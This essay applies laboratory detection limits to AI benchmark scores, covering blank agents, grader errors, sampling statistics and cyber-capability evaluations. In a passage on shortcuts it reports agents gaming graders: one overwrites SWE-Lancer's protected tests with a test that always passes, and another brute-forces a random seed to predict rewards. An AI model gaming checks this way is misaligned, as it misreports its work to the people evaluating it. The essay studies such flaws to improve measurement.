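At least some of the faulty tasks remained in 2026. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench's published grader on recorded conversations. When they altered one database change in a successful attempt, the grader correctly rejected the attempt. But an empty conversation passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks (4.3%).

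The earlier figure of 6.0% corresponds to about seven tasks. The later count may be lower because someone had corrected two of them, or because the two teams tested different versions. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the test on the airline tasks, where the problem was much larger, or on the successors τ²-bench and τ³-bench. The 38% figure may be out of date for the airline tasks, and it isn't evidence about the newer benchmarks.

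### When real agents produce nothing

Real agents sometimes behave like blanks. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an example from WildClawBench, a benchmark of long practical tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 was asked to summarize a book chapter, but it opened the chapter and then stopped without writing anything. The benchmark's check marked the submission as invalid, but the scoring program ignored the check and gave it a perfect score. When the team scored only valid submissions, the score fell to 0. This is only one task, from transcripts the team had already picked out as suspicious, so it doesn't give a floor for WildClawBench as a whole.

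A more general failure occurred in a project to translate database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Leaderboards* that an empty migration, with no translated code, beat their real agent on every headline metric they had previously published.

Two of the metrics were flawed. One counted how often PostgreSQL accepted the translated code, which was poor evidence that the code would work because PostgreSQL can accept a function without checking that the tables named inside it exist. The other ran the original and the translation and compared their outputs, but it gave two empty outputs the maximum similarity of 1.0. The original Oracle code produced no output for 11 of the first 20 test units, so an empty migration scored 1.0 on all 11 and averaged at least 0.55 across the 20.

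The team now requires any headline metric to rank a real agent above an empty one:

score of the empty agent + ε ≤ score of the reference agent

where ε is a positive margin. They also refuse to use a metric that fails this check for automatic improvement of an agent. That is sensible, because an optimiser might otherwise learn to produce nothing.

The rule is a good minimum, but a metric can pass it and still be unsound. The airline tasks fail when the reference is the GPT-4o agent, which scored 35%, because the empty agent scored 38%. They would pass with a reference agent that scored 80%, even though the floor would be the same. A tester should therefore publish the empty agent's score as well as the result of the check.

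### Subtracting the floor or removing the tasks

Once testers have measured a floor, they can use it in place of the guessing rate in the formula for the corrected score. An agent with a raw score of 60% on the airline tasks then gets (0.60 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38), or 35.5%. The GPT-4o agent that scored 35% gets −4.8%.

The formula suits a random floor, where luck is spread across all the items. With a fixed floor, it assumes that every agent passes all the tasks that the do-nothing agent passes. Real agents don't necessarily do so. Imagine two agents that each pass 30 of the 50 airline tasks:

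| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes among the 19 tasks that doing nothing passes | 19 | 5 |
| Passes among the other 31 tasks | 11 | 25 |
| Raw score | 60% | 60% |
| Score after subtracting the floor | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| Score after removing the 19 tasks | 35.5% | 80.6% |

Agent B is much better at the tasks that require a change to the database, but subtraction hides this. If an agent passes a of the 19 tasks and b of the other 31, subtraction gives (a + b − 19)/31 and removal gives b/31. These are equal only if a is 19. The GPT-4o agent scored 35%, an average of 17.5 tasks passed, and could have scored anywhere from 0 to 56% on the other 31, so its corrected score of −4.8% is no evidence that it couldn't handle bookings.

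Removal is better than subtraction here because the testers know which tasks are faulty. They should use only the blank's results to choose which tasks to remove. If they also looked at the competing agents' results, they could favour one agent, even without meaning to.

However, Agent B's score of 80.6% without the 19 removed tasks leaves out real errors. The agent wrongly changed the database in 14 of those tasks, perhaps by giving refunds that the rules forbid. Testers who can't repair the tasks should report a separate score for them.

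Repairing the tasks would be better still. The grader could require the agent to look up the booking and tell the customer why it can't give a refund. The benchmark could also pair each forbidden request with an almost identical one that the rules allow, and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly. Neither an agent that does nothing nor one that grants every request would then earn credit.

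### Different blanks find different flaws

The main objection to this approach is that each kind of blank reveals only one kind of flaw, so a do-nothing agent that scores 0 may give false reassurance. ComtradeBench, in which an agent has to download trade records from an unreliable source, remove duplicates and submit a clean set, provides good evidence of this. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom had built the benchmark, found that its original grader checked a submission's format and the agent's own account of its work, but never compared the records with the correct ones.

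The measured floor depends on which blank is used. GPT-4o-mini submitted nothing in five runs of one task and scored 0 each time, so a tester who tried only a do-nothing agent would have seen no problem. But a correctly formatted submission with no records scored about 0.65 out of 1, and one full of invented records scored 0.987, the same as a correct submission.

Real models could benefit from this too. On the same task, Llama-3.3-70B submitted no correct records in any of its five runs, yet the original grader gave it an average of 0.523. That score would look like partial success to anyone who didn't know what an empty submission could score.

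Another blank exposed a fault in the standard ComtradeBench harness, which retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results itself, leaving the model with very little to do. A fixed script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100, while Kimi and Claude models both scored 97.5. Checking the records against the correct ones would not have fixed this, because all seven models that used the standard harness on one task submitted identical, correct records.

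An older example is a "null model" that gave the same reply to every question. In 2024, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues reported in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that it had a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 judged whether each reply was better than another model's. The team had designed the reply to disrupt the layout of the judge's instructions, so it was not a neutral blank. It might have no effect on a current judge.

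Some newer benchmarks also give their AI graders more to check. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of office and personal tasks. AI graders compare the agent's database changes and final message with reference versions, and a separate program also checks the database. An attempt must pass every check that applies to the task. Human reviewers agreed with the AI graders' majority decisions in 92% to 100% of the cases they examined, depending on the check.

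A do-nothing agent should rarely pass a MultiVerse task, because every reference solution uses at least three different tools. Even if it failed all 396 public tasks, the true floor for new tasks of the same kind could still be as high as about 0.75%.

For MultiVerse, a more worrying blank is a capable agent that can't ask questions, because some of the tasks test whether an agent asks the user for missing information. In one set of these tasks, agents never consulted the user in 29.5% of attempts, and 4.7% of those attempts passed anyway, usually because a default choice happened to match the expected answer or because other data hinted at it. The floor for measuring the ability to ask is therefore probably above 0.

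### What the laboratory rule adds

Clinical laboratories accept that one blank is not enough, so EP17 calls for at least four. The objection is therefore a good reason for using more blanks rather than none.

EP17's way of combining the results needs a change for benchmarks, however, because the 95th percentile of the pooled blank results would depend on how often testers ran each blank. If 58 of 60 results on ComtradeBench came from a do-nothing agent and two from the agent that invents records, the LoB would be 0. It is safer to calculate a limit for each blank and use the highest, as EP17 does with two or three reagent lots.

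The analogy also has a weakness that more blanks can't remove. A laboratory can draw its blanks at random from a real population, such as people who have not taken a drug, and a larger sample will represent that population better. Benchmark testers have no such population of agents without the tested ability, so they invent their blanks. The highest score from a set of blanks is therefore only a lower bound on the floor, because an untested blank might score higher.

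Some flaws also take skill to exploit. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the files inside without the password. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without doing the jobs. In an experiment by Shao and colleagues, an agent tried about 200,000 starting values for a random number generator until it could predict the "random" rewards, which raised its score from about 0.4 to 1.0.

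These agents are more like samples containing an interfering substance, which produces a signal but isn't the analyte, than like blanks. Testers need to look for such shortcuts separately, by attacking the benchmark themselves and reading the transcripts of high-scoring runs.

### A set of blanks for agent benchmarks

The cases above suggest the following set. It is a proposal, and no standard requires it.

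| Blank | What it does | Flaw it can expose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | Stops immediately | The correct outcome is an unchanged system | 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks |
| Empty submission | Submits the right format with no content | The grader rewards format | About 0.65 on ComtradeBench |
| Invented submission | Submits plausible but false content | The grader never checks the content | 0.987 on ComtradeBench |
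| Data dump | Outputs everything it can read | The grader looks for a phrase anywhere in a reply | 9.6% on τ-bench's retail tasks |
| Constant answer | Gives the same reply to every task | An AI grader responds to something other than the answer's quality | 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
| Fixed script | Follows set steps without a model | The harness does the work | 96.8 out of 100 on ComtradeBench |
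| Blocked step | Runs a capable model that can't take the step being tested | A default choice is often right | No direct test, but 4.7% of MultiVerse attempts without a question passed |

Testers should run each blank on every task with the same harness and grader that real agents will use. One run is enough if the task and grader are deterministic. Testers should repeat the runs if the grader is an AI, because Grynets and colleagues found that one AI grader changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Testers can then repair or remove the tasks that a blank reliably passes and run the whole set again. The highest LoB that remains is the threshold for real agents, and testers should measure it again after any change to the tasks, grader or harness.

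Most of these blanks take little compute to measure. Zhang and colleagues checked three benchmarks in seconds, using recorded or forged submissions and without calling a model. The last blank in the table takes much more compute because it uses a capable model.

A set of blanks can't show whether a grader rejects good work, because blanks are supposed to fail. This error is common too. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 16 cases the grader had rejected an acceptable result, and in seven the task was broken. For example, one task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

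Testers should therefore run a known correct solution alongside the blanks. This would have caught the problem with the battery task, but it tests only one way of succeeding. Yang and colleagues made sure that the reference solution to every MultiVerse task passed, yet they estimate that the program checking the database still wrongly rejected about 2.1% of attempts before they corrected it. Running several different correct solutions would be a better test, for the same reason that running several different blanks is better than running one.

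## The case that one verified success is enough

On some tasks, a random guesser or a do-nothing agent would almost never succeed. For example, an agent that types random commands won't take over a company's computer network. Some evaluators treat the chance score on such tasks as zero, so a single success proves that a model has the ability, provided someone has checked that the success is real. On this view, a score of 1% establishes as firmly as a score of 60% that the model can do the task, although the two scores imply very different reliability.

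A verified success shows that an AI model has an ability, whereas a failure may only reflect a lack of time, luck or suitable tools. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, build a theoretical model on this asymmetry, estimating a system's ability from the hardest test it passes. Successes must be verified because a single false positive on a very hard test would raise the estimate.

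### Why the position appeals for dangerous abilities

In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. The model finished it three times and completed 22 steps on average. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* concluded that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks without human help. The 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate is 7% to 65%, and the conclusion holds anywhere in that range.

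The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a better-defended network with no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. One success would have shown that GPT-6.2 Astra could break in. The other 11 show that it can do so reliably, since a model with a true success rate below 78% would succeed in all 12 runs less than 5% of the time.

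A low success rate can still be alarming. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, argues in *When Success Rates Mislead* that a success rate such as 1% can give the wrong impression, and recommends reporting a measure of cost beside it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, put the median cost of the model's successful runs at $168. If every attempt by another model cost that much and one in a hundred succeeded, each success would cost $16,800 on average, which a criminal group could easily afford.

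This reasoning works because an attacker knows when an attack has succeeded and can ignore the 99 failures, whereas a patient who gets one correct diagnosis among a hundred can't tell which one it is. It also requires that failed attempts don't stop the attacker from trying again. The April test had no penalty for setting off security alerts, but on a real network the first few failed attempts might alert the defenders and end the attack.

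Some evaluations target real software. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, success rates on the company's FrontierCyber benchmark remained low, but each solved challenge meant that a model had compromised a current, commonly used system. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* later reported that the newer model had found and exploited several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some in widely used software and mobile devices. For the people who use those systems, one such discovery matters more than the success rate.

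### Detection when the background is zero

Currie's work on radioactivity provides a laboratory basis for this position. If the background is exactly zero, any count is evidence of a source, and NIST's history of his paper gives the critical level in this case as 0 counts.

The detection limit is higher, because a weak source may produce no counts during the measurement. If a source produces L counts on average, the probability of seeing none is e⁻ᴸ. Setting this to 5% gives L = ln 20, or 3.00. Currie's original approximation gave 2.71, which is 1.645 squared. The determination limit is 100 counts, where the standard deviation is 10 counts, or 10%.

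The same figures apply approximately to a benchmark that no blank can pass. The LoB is zero successes, and the LoD is the true success rate that would produce three successes on average, or about 3% for 100 attempts. For a CV of 10%, the LoQ is the rate that would produce about 100 successes, as long as successes are rare. One success in 100 attempts is therefore enough to detect an ability but not to measure it, since the true rate could be between 0.03% and 5.4%.

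A score of 1% should be compared with the LoB, so its being below the LoD of 3% is no reason to dismiss that success. EPA's *Detection and Quantification Capabilities*, a chapter of a manual for radiation laboratories, warns that it is common but incorrect to decide whether a substance is present by comparing its measured concentration with the detection limit.

### Probit regression

Tests for viral genes also have a background of zero, because a sample with no virus contains nothing for the test to copy. These tests use the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a stretch of DNA or RNA until there is enough to detect. Vaks explains in *New Method of Evaluation of Limit of Detection in Molecular Diagnostics* that the LoB is therefore zero and that the LoD is the concentration the test detects 95% of the time. If one copy of the gene is enough for a positive result, the LoD is an average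 of ln 20, or about three, copies per reaction, which matches Currie's figure.

EP17 recommends finding this concentration by experiment. A manufacturer dilutes the virus to several known concentrations, tests each one many times and records the hit rate, which is the share of positive results. The hit rates form an S-shaped curve when plotted against concentration. Probit regression turns the curve into a straight line, as Westgard and Westgard (2020), in *Probit Analysis 1*, show step by step:

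1. Convert each hit rate to a position on the normal distribution, in SDs from the middle. A hit rate of 50% becomes 0, and 95% becomes 1.645.
2. Take the logarithm of each concentration.
3. Fit a straight line through the points.
4. Find the concentration at which the line reaches 1.645.

In one of their examples, the fitted line is −1.647 + 2.062 × log₁₀(concentration). It reaches 1.645 when the logarithm is about 1.6, so the LoD is about 39 units.

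The result can depend heavily on a single point. Vaks gives these data for an HIV test, with concentrations in international units per millilitre (IU/mL). The last column is calculated from the hit rates:

| Concentration (IU/mL) | Positive results out of 63 | Hit rate | SDs from the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 18 | 28.6% | −0.57 |
| 4.5 | 30 | 47.6% | −0.06 |
| 7.5 | 36 | 57.1% | 0.18 |
| 15 | 54 | 85.7% | 1.07 |
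| 30 | 62 | 98.4% | 2.15 |

Probit regression put the LoD at 34.6 IU/mL, although the test had detected 98.4% of samples at 30 IU/mL. The confidence interval ran from 15.7 to 520.7. Vaks suspected that the weakest sample contained more virus than intended. He also fitted a curve derived from the probability that a sample contains at least one copy, which gave an LoD of 22.0 IU/mL and a much narrower interval of 18.6 to 26.1.

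Benchmark testers can't dilute a model's ability to produce the data points for a probit curve, but they can use a theoretical curve, as Vaks did. If a model succeeds on each independent attempt with probability p, it succeeds at least once in n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

### What zero successes show

The same formula gives the meaning of a score of zero. A model fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest true success rate that is still reasonably compatible with no successes:

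highest rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 50 attempts, this is 5.8%. A model that fails all 50 could still succeed about once in every 17 attempts.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest true success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 299 | 0.997% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |

Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answers except in the first row. Doctors call this shortcut the "rule of three" and use it for complications that haven't yet occurred. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the idea to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed in 1983 that observing zero events doesn't show that the risk is zero.

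To plan a test, solve for n instead:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

A tester needs 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success when the true success rate is 5%, and 299 attempts when it is 1%. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses this calculation as a stopping rule, under which a tester treats a success rate as practically zero after that many straight failures.

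Ten attempts per task is a small number by this standard. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, evaluators counted a hacking challenge as solved if any of ten 15-minute attempts succeeded. A model with a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt would fail all ten about 35% of the time.

Rarer events need far more attempts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a test in which 520 prompts produce no harmful answers. That result is 0.77 times as likely if the true rate of harmful answers is 0.1% as if it is 0.05%, so it barely distinguishes the two rates. Lowering the ratio to 0.05 would take about 6,000 prompts with no harmful answers.

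### When attempts share tasks

These calculations assume independent attempts, but repeated attempts at the same task often aren't independent. Suppose a model can reliably do 5% of the tasks of some kind and can never do the others. If testers give it 60 different tasks, it will fail them all only 4.6% of the time. If they give it six tasks and ten attempts at each, it will fail all 60 attempts 74% of the time (0.95⁶), because all ten attempts at a task will have the same result.

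Most models will fall between this case and one in which every attempt has the same chance of success. Testers who want to know about a whole class of tasks should therefore add tasks before they add attempts. For one particular task, such as breaking into one network, repeated attempts are the right evidence, but the formula then bounds the success rate on that task only.

A model can also fail a long task before it reaches the part that tests the skill in question. Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, in the April tests. The AI Security Institute cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office network that came first. The institute later reported that a newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

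Testing the steps separately avoids this problem and can give a tighter limit. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a bound from reliability engineering for systems that fail only if every component fails. The same bound applies to an attack that needs several steps, because the chance of completing them all can't exceed the chance of completing the hardest one. If a model fails 30 independent tests of one step and 30 of another, its chance of completing both is at most about 3/60, or 5%. This holds even if a model that succeeds at one step is more likely to succeed at the other.

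### A grader that is wrong 1% of the time

So far the background has been exactly zero, but graders make mistakes. Suppose a grader wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts, at random, and never rejects a real success. A model without the ability makes one attempt at each of 100 tasks:

| Passes | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6% |
| 1 | 37.0% |
| 2 | 18.5% |
| 3 | 6.1% |
| 4 or more | 1.8% |

The model gets at least one pass 63% of the time, so a single pass is no longer evidence of the ability. The LoB is three passes, because the probability of at most two is 92.1%, below the required 95%. A model needs four passes to exceed the LoB, and it gets at least four 95% of the time if its pass rate is about 7.6%. Some of those passes are grading errors, so the LoD as a true success rate is about 6.6%. With a perfect grader, the LoD would be 3.0%.

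PCR laboratories sometimes accept the same trade-off. A trace of virus from one sample can contaminate another, so some tests, Vaks notes, require more than one copy of the gene for a positive result. Requiring four copies instead of one raises the LoD from 3.0 copies to about 7.8.

The chance that a pass is real also depends on how often the model succeeds. With this grader, 96% of passes are real for a model with a true success rate of 20%, about half for a model at 1%, and only 9% for a model at 0.1%. Grader errors therefore weaken this position most at very low scores, which is where its supporters want to use it.

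### How often graders pass wrong work

Measured error rates can be far above 1%. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software bugs. An AI agent writes a patch (a change to the code), and the grader runs tests to see whether it works. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stricter tests for about half of the bugs, partly by inventing plausible but wrong patches and checking whether the tests caught them. The stricter tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

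The LoB calculation requires the share of failures that the tests pass, not the share of passes that are wrong. If the stricter tests are correct, the leading agent failed 37.8% of the tasks, and the original tests wrongly passed it on 16.6% of all tasks. The original tests therefore passed 44% of this agent's failures.

Each bug in SWE-bench comes with tests that the unrepaired code fails, so a blank, meaning an empty patch, can't pass. But the leading agent's wrong patches fixed enough of the problem to satisfy weak tests. The floor measured with an empty patch could therefore be zero even though many passes are wrong. One pass would still show that an agent can write a plausible patch, but it wouldn't prove that the agent can fix a bug correctly.

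Running more of the existing tests catches a few more wrong patches. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that running all of the developers' tests lowered agents' scores by 4.5 percentage points on average. To find wrong patches that passed even those tests, the study then generated new tests that expose differences in behaviour between patches.

Stricter tests can also reject good work. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) checks whether tests accept incorrect patches or reject correct ones by running each set of tests on known examples of both, across 619 tasks. Its strictest measure gives credit only if the tests reproduce the original bug, reject every incorrect patch and accept every correct one. Without such a check, some of the fall in the leading agent's score might come from new mistakes in the stricter tests.

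### The floor of Humanity's Last Exam

A supposedly zero floor can be wrong even without grader errors. Humanity's Last Exam (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level academic questions chosen because models had failed them. Its designers tried each proposed question on several leading models. They rejected an exact-answer question if any model got it right, and a multiple-choice question if the models did at least as well on average as random guessing. About 13,000 questions survived from more than 70,000 attempts, and human experts then reviewed them.

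A model that fails a question once may still answer it correctly on another run. Otherwise, similar models would have scored close to zero on the final set, but GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues attribute the nonzero scores to randomness in the models' answers. Suppose five models each have a one-in-five chance of answering a question correctly. All five will fail it about a third of the time (0.8⁵), so many such questions will pass the filter, and each model will still have a one-in-five chance of answering them on the next run.

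Some of the correct answers could also be guesses. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options. If they all had five, a program that guessed on these 600 questions and left the rest blank would average 120 correct answers, or 4.8% of the benchmark, and the LoB would be about 5.4%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored below this limit. More options per question would lower it, but some exact answers can also be guessed, which would raise it. For example, one sample question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports, and a program could try small whole numbers.

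Phan and colleagues warned that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress". Grok 2 scored 3.0%, which differed from GPT-4o's score by only about eight questions. But o1 scored 8.0%, or about 200 correct answers, well above what guessing on the multiple-choice questions would produce. Even a correct answer that a model can't reliably repeat can be evidence of ability if the answer is hard enough to guess.

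Those scores are out of date. The top score on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard is now 54.8%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 46.1%, each with a margin of error of about two points. At these levels, the exact position of the floor hardly affects the judgement of whether the models can answer such questions. The updated version of the benchmark, HLE-Rolling, addresses noise in the original dataset that may limit how high scores can go.

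### Checking a single success

Examining the successes themselves is much easier than measuring the grader's errors to justify a zero background. If a model passes three tasks out of 100, a tester has only three transcripts to read. For the LoB on 100 tasks to be zero, the grader must wrongly pass no more than about one failure in 1,950. Showing this with 95% confidence would require grading about 5,800 known failures without a single wrong pass.

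The tester should first check the result with something other than the original grader. For a software patch, this means new tests and an expert's review. For a previously unknown vulnerability, the tester can repeat the attack on a fresh copy of the software and ask its maker to confirm the flaw.

The tester also has to find out how the model succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error gave the model a head start in the Zero Energy test. The model did take over the network, but the head start makes this weaker evidence that it could take over a network without the error. If every run has the same error, 12 successes don't solve this problem any better than one does. The tester needs to correct the setup and run the test again.

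Unpublished attempts count too, as they do when testers choose the best of several prompts. Even when the guessing rate is only one in 10,000 per task, running five models ten times on each of 100 tasks gives a 39% chance of at least one lucky pass. The report of a success should therefore include the total number of attempts.

Finally, the tester can run the model again on the same task or a close variant. A second success would practically rule out a lucky guess that had a one in 10,000 chance of being right. Failing to repeat the success is much weaker evidence, because a model with a true success rate of 5% has a 60% chance of failing all of ten further attempts. The tester would need to run that model 59 more times to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed again.

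## The case against detection limits for benchmarks

A verified success shows that a model can do one particular task, but people usually read a benchmark score as a sign of a broader ability, such as skill at science or coding. The three limits assume that this ability behaves like a substance in blood, which can be absent or present in a small or large amount. A critic could argue that abilities don't behave this way, and that sorting results by limits throws away information, even in chemistry. No published work seems to make either argument about benchmark detection limits, but most of the first comes from test theory and most of the second from analytical chemistry.

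### Clotting times and mixed benchmarks

EP17 itself names tests that the limits don't suit. Two common screening tests, prothrombin time and activated partial thromboplastin time, measure how long a blood sample takes to clot. The result depends on many proteins, enzymes and cofactors, and Pierson-Perry and colleagues write that there is "no clear unique measurand". Because the tests don't measure any single quantity, they have no detection limit. Manufacturers set the tests' range by how long the instrument needs to mix the sample and how long it is worth waiting for a clot.

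On a benchmark that mixes biology, law and programming, two models could both score five points above the floor, one because it knows some biology and the other because it can write simple programs. Describing both as having "a small amount of ability" would hide that they have no ability in common.

Researchers have used factor analysis to test whether benchmarks measure one thing. The method looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the scores of 96 model configurations on the same twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and a standard rule for counting factors gave only one. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance across 156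 models and ten benchmarks. Both studies took their scores from Artificial Analysis, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

Zhu's other test supported the opposite conclusion. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted the missing scores from the other eleven. Three factors predicted them slightly better than one with linear methods, which were the most accurate, but worse with methods based on decision trees. Earlier studies found between one and eight factors, partly because they used different rules for counting them.

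Even a clear single factor would be weaker support for detection limits than it seems. New models tend to be better than old ones at nearly everything, so benchmark scores can be correlated even if they measure different abilities. Release date alone explained half of the variation in Zhu's main factor. Height and vocabulary are also strongly correlated among children of different ages, but it wouldn't make sense to measure them on one scale. These correlations also come from whole leaderboards, so they provide little evidence of what a score just above the floor reflects.

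### Whether "no ability" is a definite state

Some substances can be completely absent. In *What should be done with results below the detection limit?* (2001), the Royal Society of Chemistry's Analytical Methods Committee gives the example of a banned growth promoter in a pig's liver. The true amount could be exactly zero, unless someone has given the pig the drug.

Whether an ability can be zero depends on what one takes an ability to be. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of ability has already assumed a theory of ability, usually without stating it. They contrast two theories from educational testing. Classical test theory treats a score as a true score plus random error. Under this theory, "no ability" could simply mean a true score equal to the floor. Item response theory instead places abilities and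 item difficulties on the same scale. In its simplest version, a test-taker with ability θ succeeds on an item of difficulty b with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(b − θ))

A model three units below an item's difficulty succeeds 4.7% of the time, and one five units below succeeds 0.7% of the time. The probability is above zero everywhere on the scale, so no point on it represents a model that lacks the ability.

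The theory's lack of a zero doesn't rule out a detection limit, because the LoB requires a blank, not a zero on a scale of ability. On 100 free-text items of equal difficulty that no blank can pass, the LoD is a success rate of about 3%, which is 3.5 units below the items' difficulty on the scale above. If the items were two units easier, the LoD would be two units lower on that scale.

Unlike clotting tests, benchmarks also have a definite result for a blank. Blood with no clotting factors would never clot, so the instrument would time out. A random guesser on four-option items averages 25%, whatever mix of subjects they cover. A score above the LoB is therefore evidence of something beyond luck, but it doesn't identify the cause.

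Jo and Wilson raise a more practical problem: a model's success rate depends on the particular wording of the items. They tested seven small open models on eight tasks and compared each score on the original wording with the average over many rewordings. In 38 of the 56 comparisons, the original wording gave a systematically different score, by up to 15 percentage points in either direction. They found the same kind of bias in GPT-4.1, though current models may be less sensitive.

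The wording of the items doesn't affect a random guesser's expected score, so it doesn't change the LoB, but it can hide a model's real ability. Suppose a model averages 45% over all reasonable wordings of a test with 198 four-option items, but only 30% on the published wording. It will fail to exceed the LoB of 30.3% more often than not, although its average is well above the calculated LoD of 36.1%. Jo and Wilson recommend using several wordings of each item, which would make the LoD apply to the questions rather than to one wording of them.

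### Narrow task sets

The obvious reply to the clotting-time objection is to test one thing at a time. A laboratory test for a single clotting factor can have a detection limit. Benchmark designers can similarly group items that need the same skill and calculate limits for each group. They can check that a group measures the intended skill by using a criterion from *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). By this criterion, models that do well on one mathematics benchmark should do well on another, but their scores should agree less closely with those on benchmarks of other skills.

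Scoring part of a test separately can reveal an ability that the total score does not. Suppose ten of the 198 items need one skill, and a model always answers those ten correctly but guesses on the rest. Its total exceeds the LoB in only 27% of runs. On those ten items alone, the LoB is five correct answers, so the model exceeds it in every run.

Splitting a test can also hide an ability that the total score reveals. A model that can answer 27 questions correctly without guessing, spread evenly over all the subjects, exceeds the LoB for the whole test 95% of the time. If the designers split the test into eleven sets of 18 items, only two or three of those questions fall in each set, and the model exceeds the LoB of any given set at most 15% of the time. A random guesser has a 19% chance of exceeding the LoB on at least one set. Designers should therefore choose the sets before seeing any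 results, and only where they have good reason to think that the skills are separate.

### A test-taker with a known amount of knowledge

Even with narrow sets, it is still hard to find a model with a small, known amount of ability. EP17 lets manufacturers make low-level samples by diluting a stronger sample or adding the substance to a weaker one ("spiking"). The benchmark equivalent is a program that has the correct answers to a fixed number of items and guesses on the rest.

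On 198 four-option items, such a program would exceed the LoB of 60 correct answers this often:

| Answers known | Share known | Average score | Runs above the LoB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25.0% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 5.1% | 28.8% | 27% |
| 20 | 10.1% | 32.6% | 75% |
| 27 | 13.6% | 35.2% | 95% |
| 30 | 15.2% | 36.4% | 98% |

The last column is like the hit rates that PCR laboratories get from a series of dilutions. The LoD is 27 known answers, because 26 would give a rate just below 95%.

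The same method works on agent benchmarks, which have no guessing rate. On τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, a program could submit the correct solution to three tasks chosen at random and do nothing on the rest. An agent that does nothing passes 19 tasks, so the program beats that score unless all three of its solutions fall among those 19, which has a probability of 19/50 × 18/49 × 17/48, or 4.9%. With the do-nothing agent as the only blank, the LoD is therefore three known solutions, or 6% of the tasks.

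EP17 requires diluted and spiked samples to behave like real patients' samples. A program with an answer key may fail the equivalent requirement, because real weak models have partial knowledge, give certain wrong answers more often than others and sometimes write answers that the grader can't read. A more realistic sample would use a strong model's outputs on a random 15% of the items and a blank's outputs on the rest, all marked by the real grader. Testers could then compare its scatter with that of real models with similar scores.

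This gives the LoD as a number of known answers. It is the smallest amount of knowledge the test can detect, but it doesn't show whether that knowledge amounts to one ability. The single-quantity objection is therefore a good reason to describe a detected ability narrowly, but not to give up on detecting it.

### What chemists report below the limit

The objection about lost information has a long history in chemistry. The Analytical Methods Committee compared five ways to report a result below the detection limit:

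- "not detected"
- "less than" the limit
- zero
- an arbitrary fraction of the limit, such as half
- the measured value with its uncertainty

The committee considered "not detected" the worst, because it contains almost no information, and the measured value with its uncertainty the best, because a reader can derive any of the others from it. Senn, Holford and Hockey (2012), in *The ghosts of departed quantities*, made a similar complaint about drug development, where it is common to set aside any measurement below the LoQ, a requirement they called "not necessarily logical".

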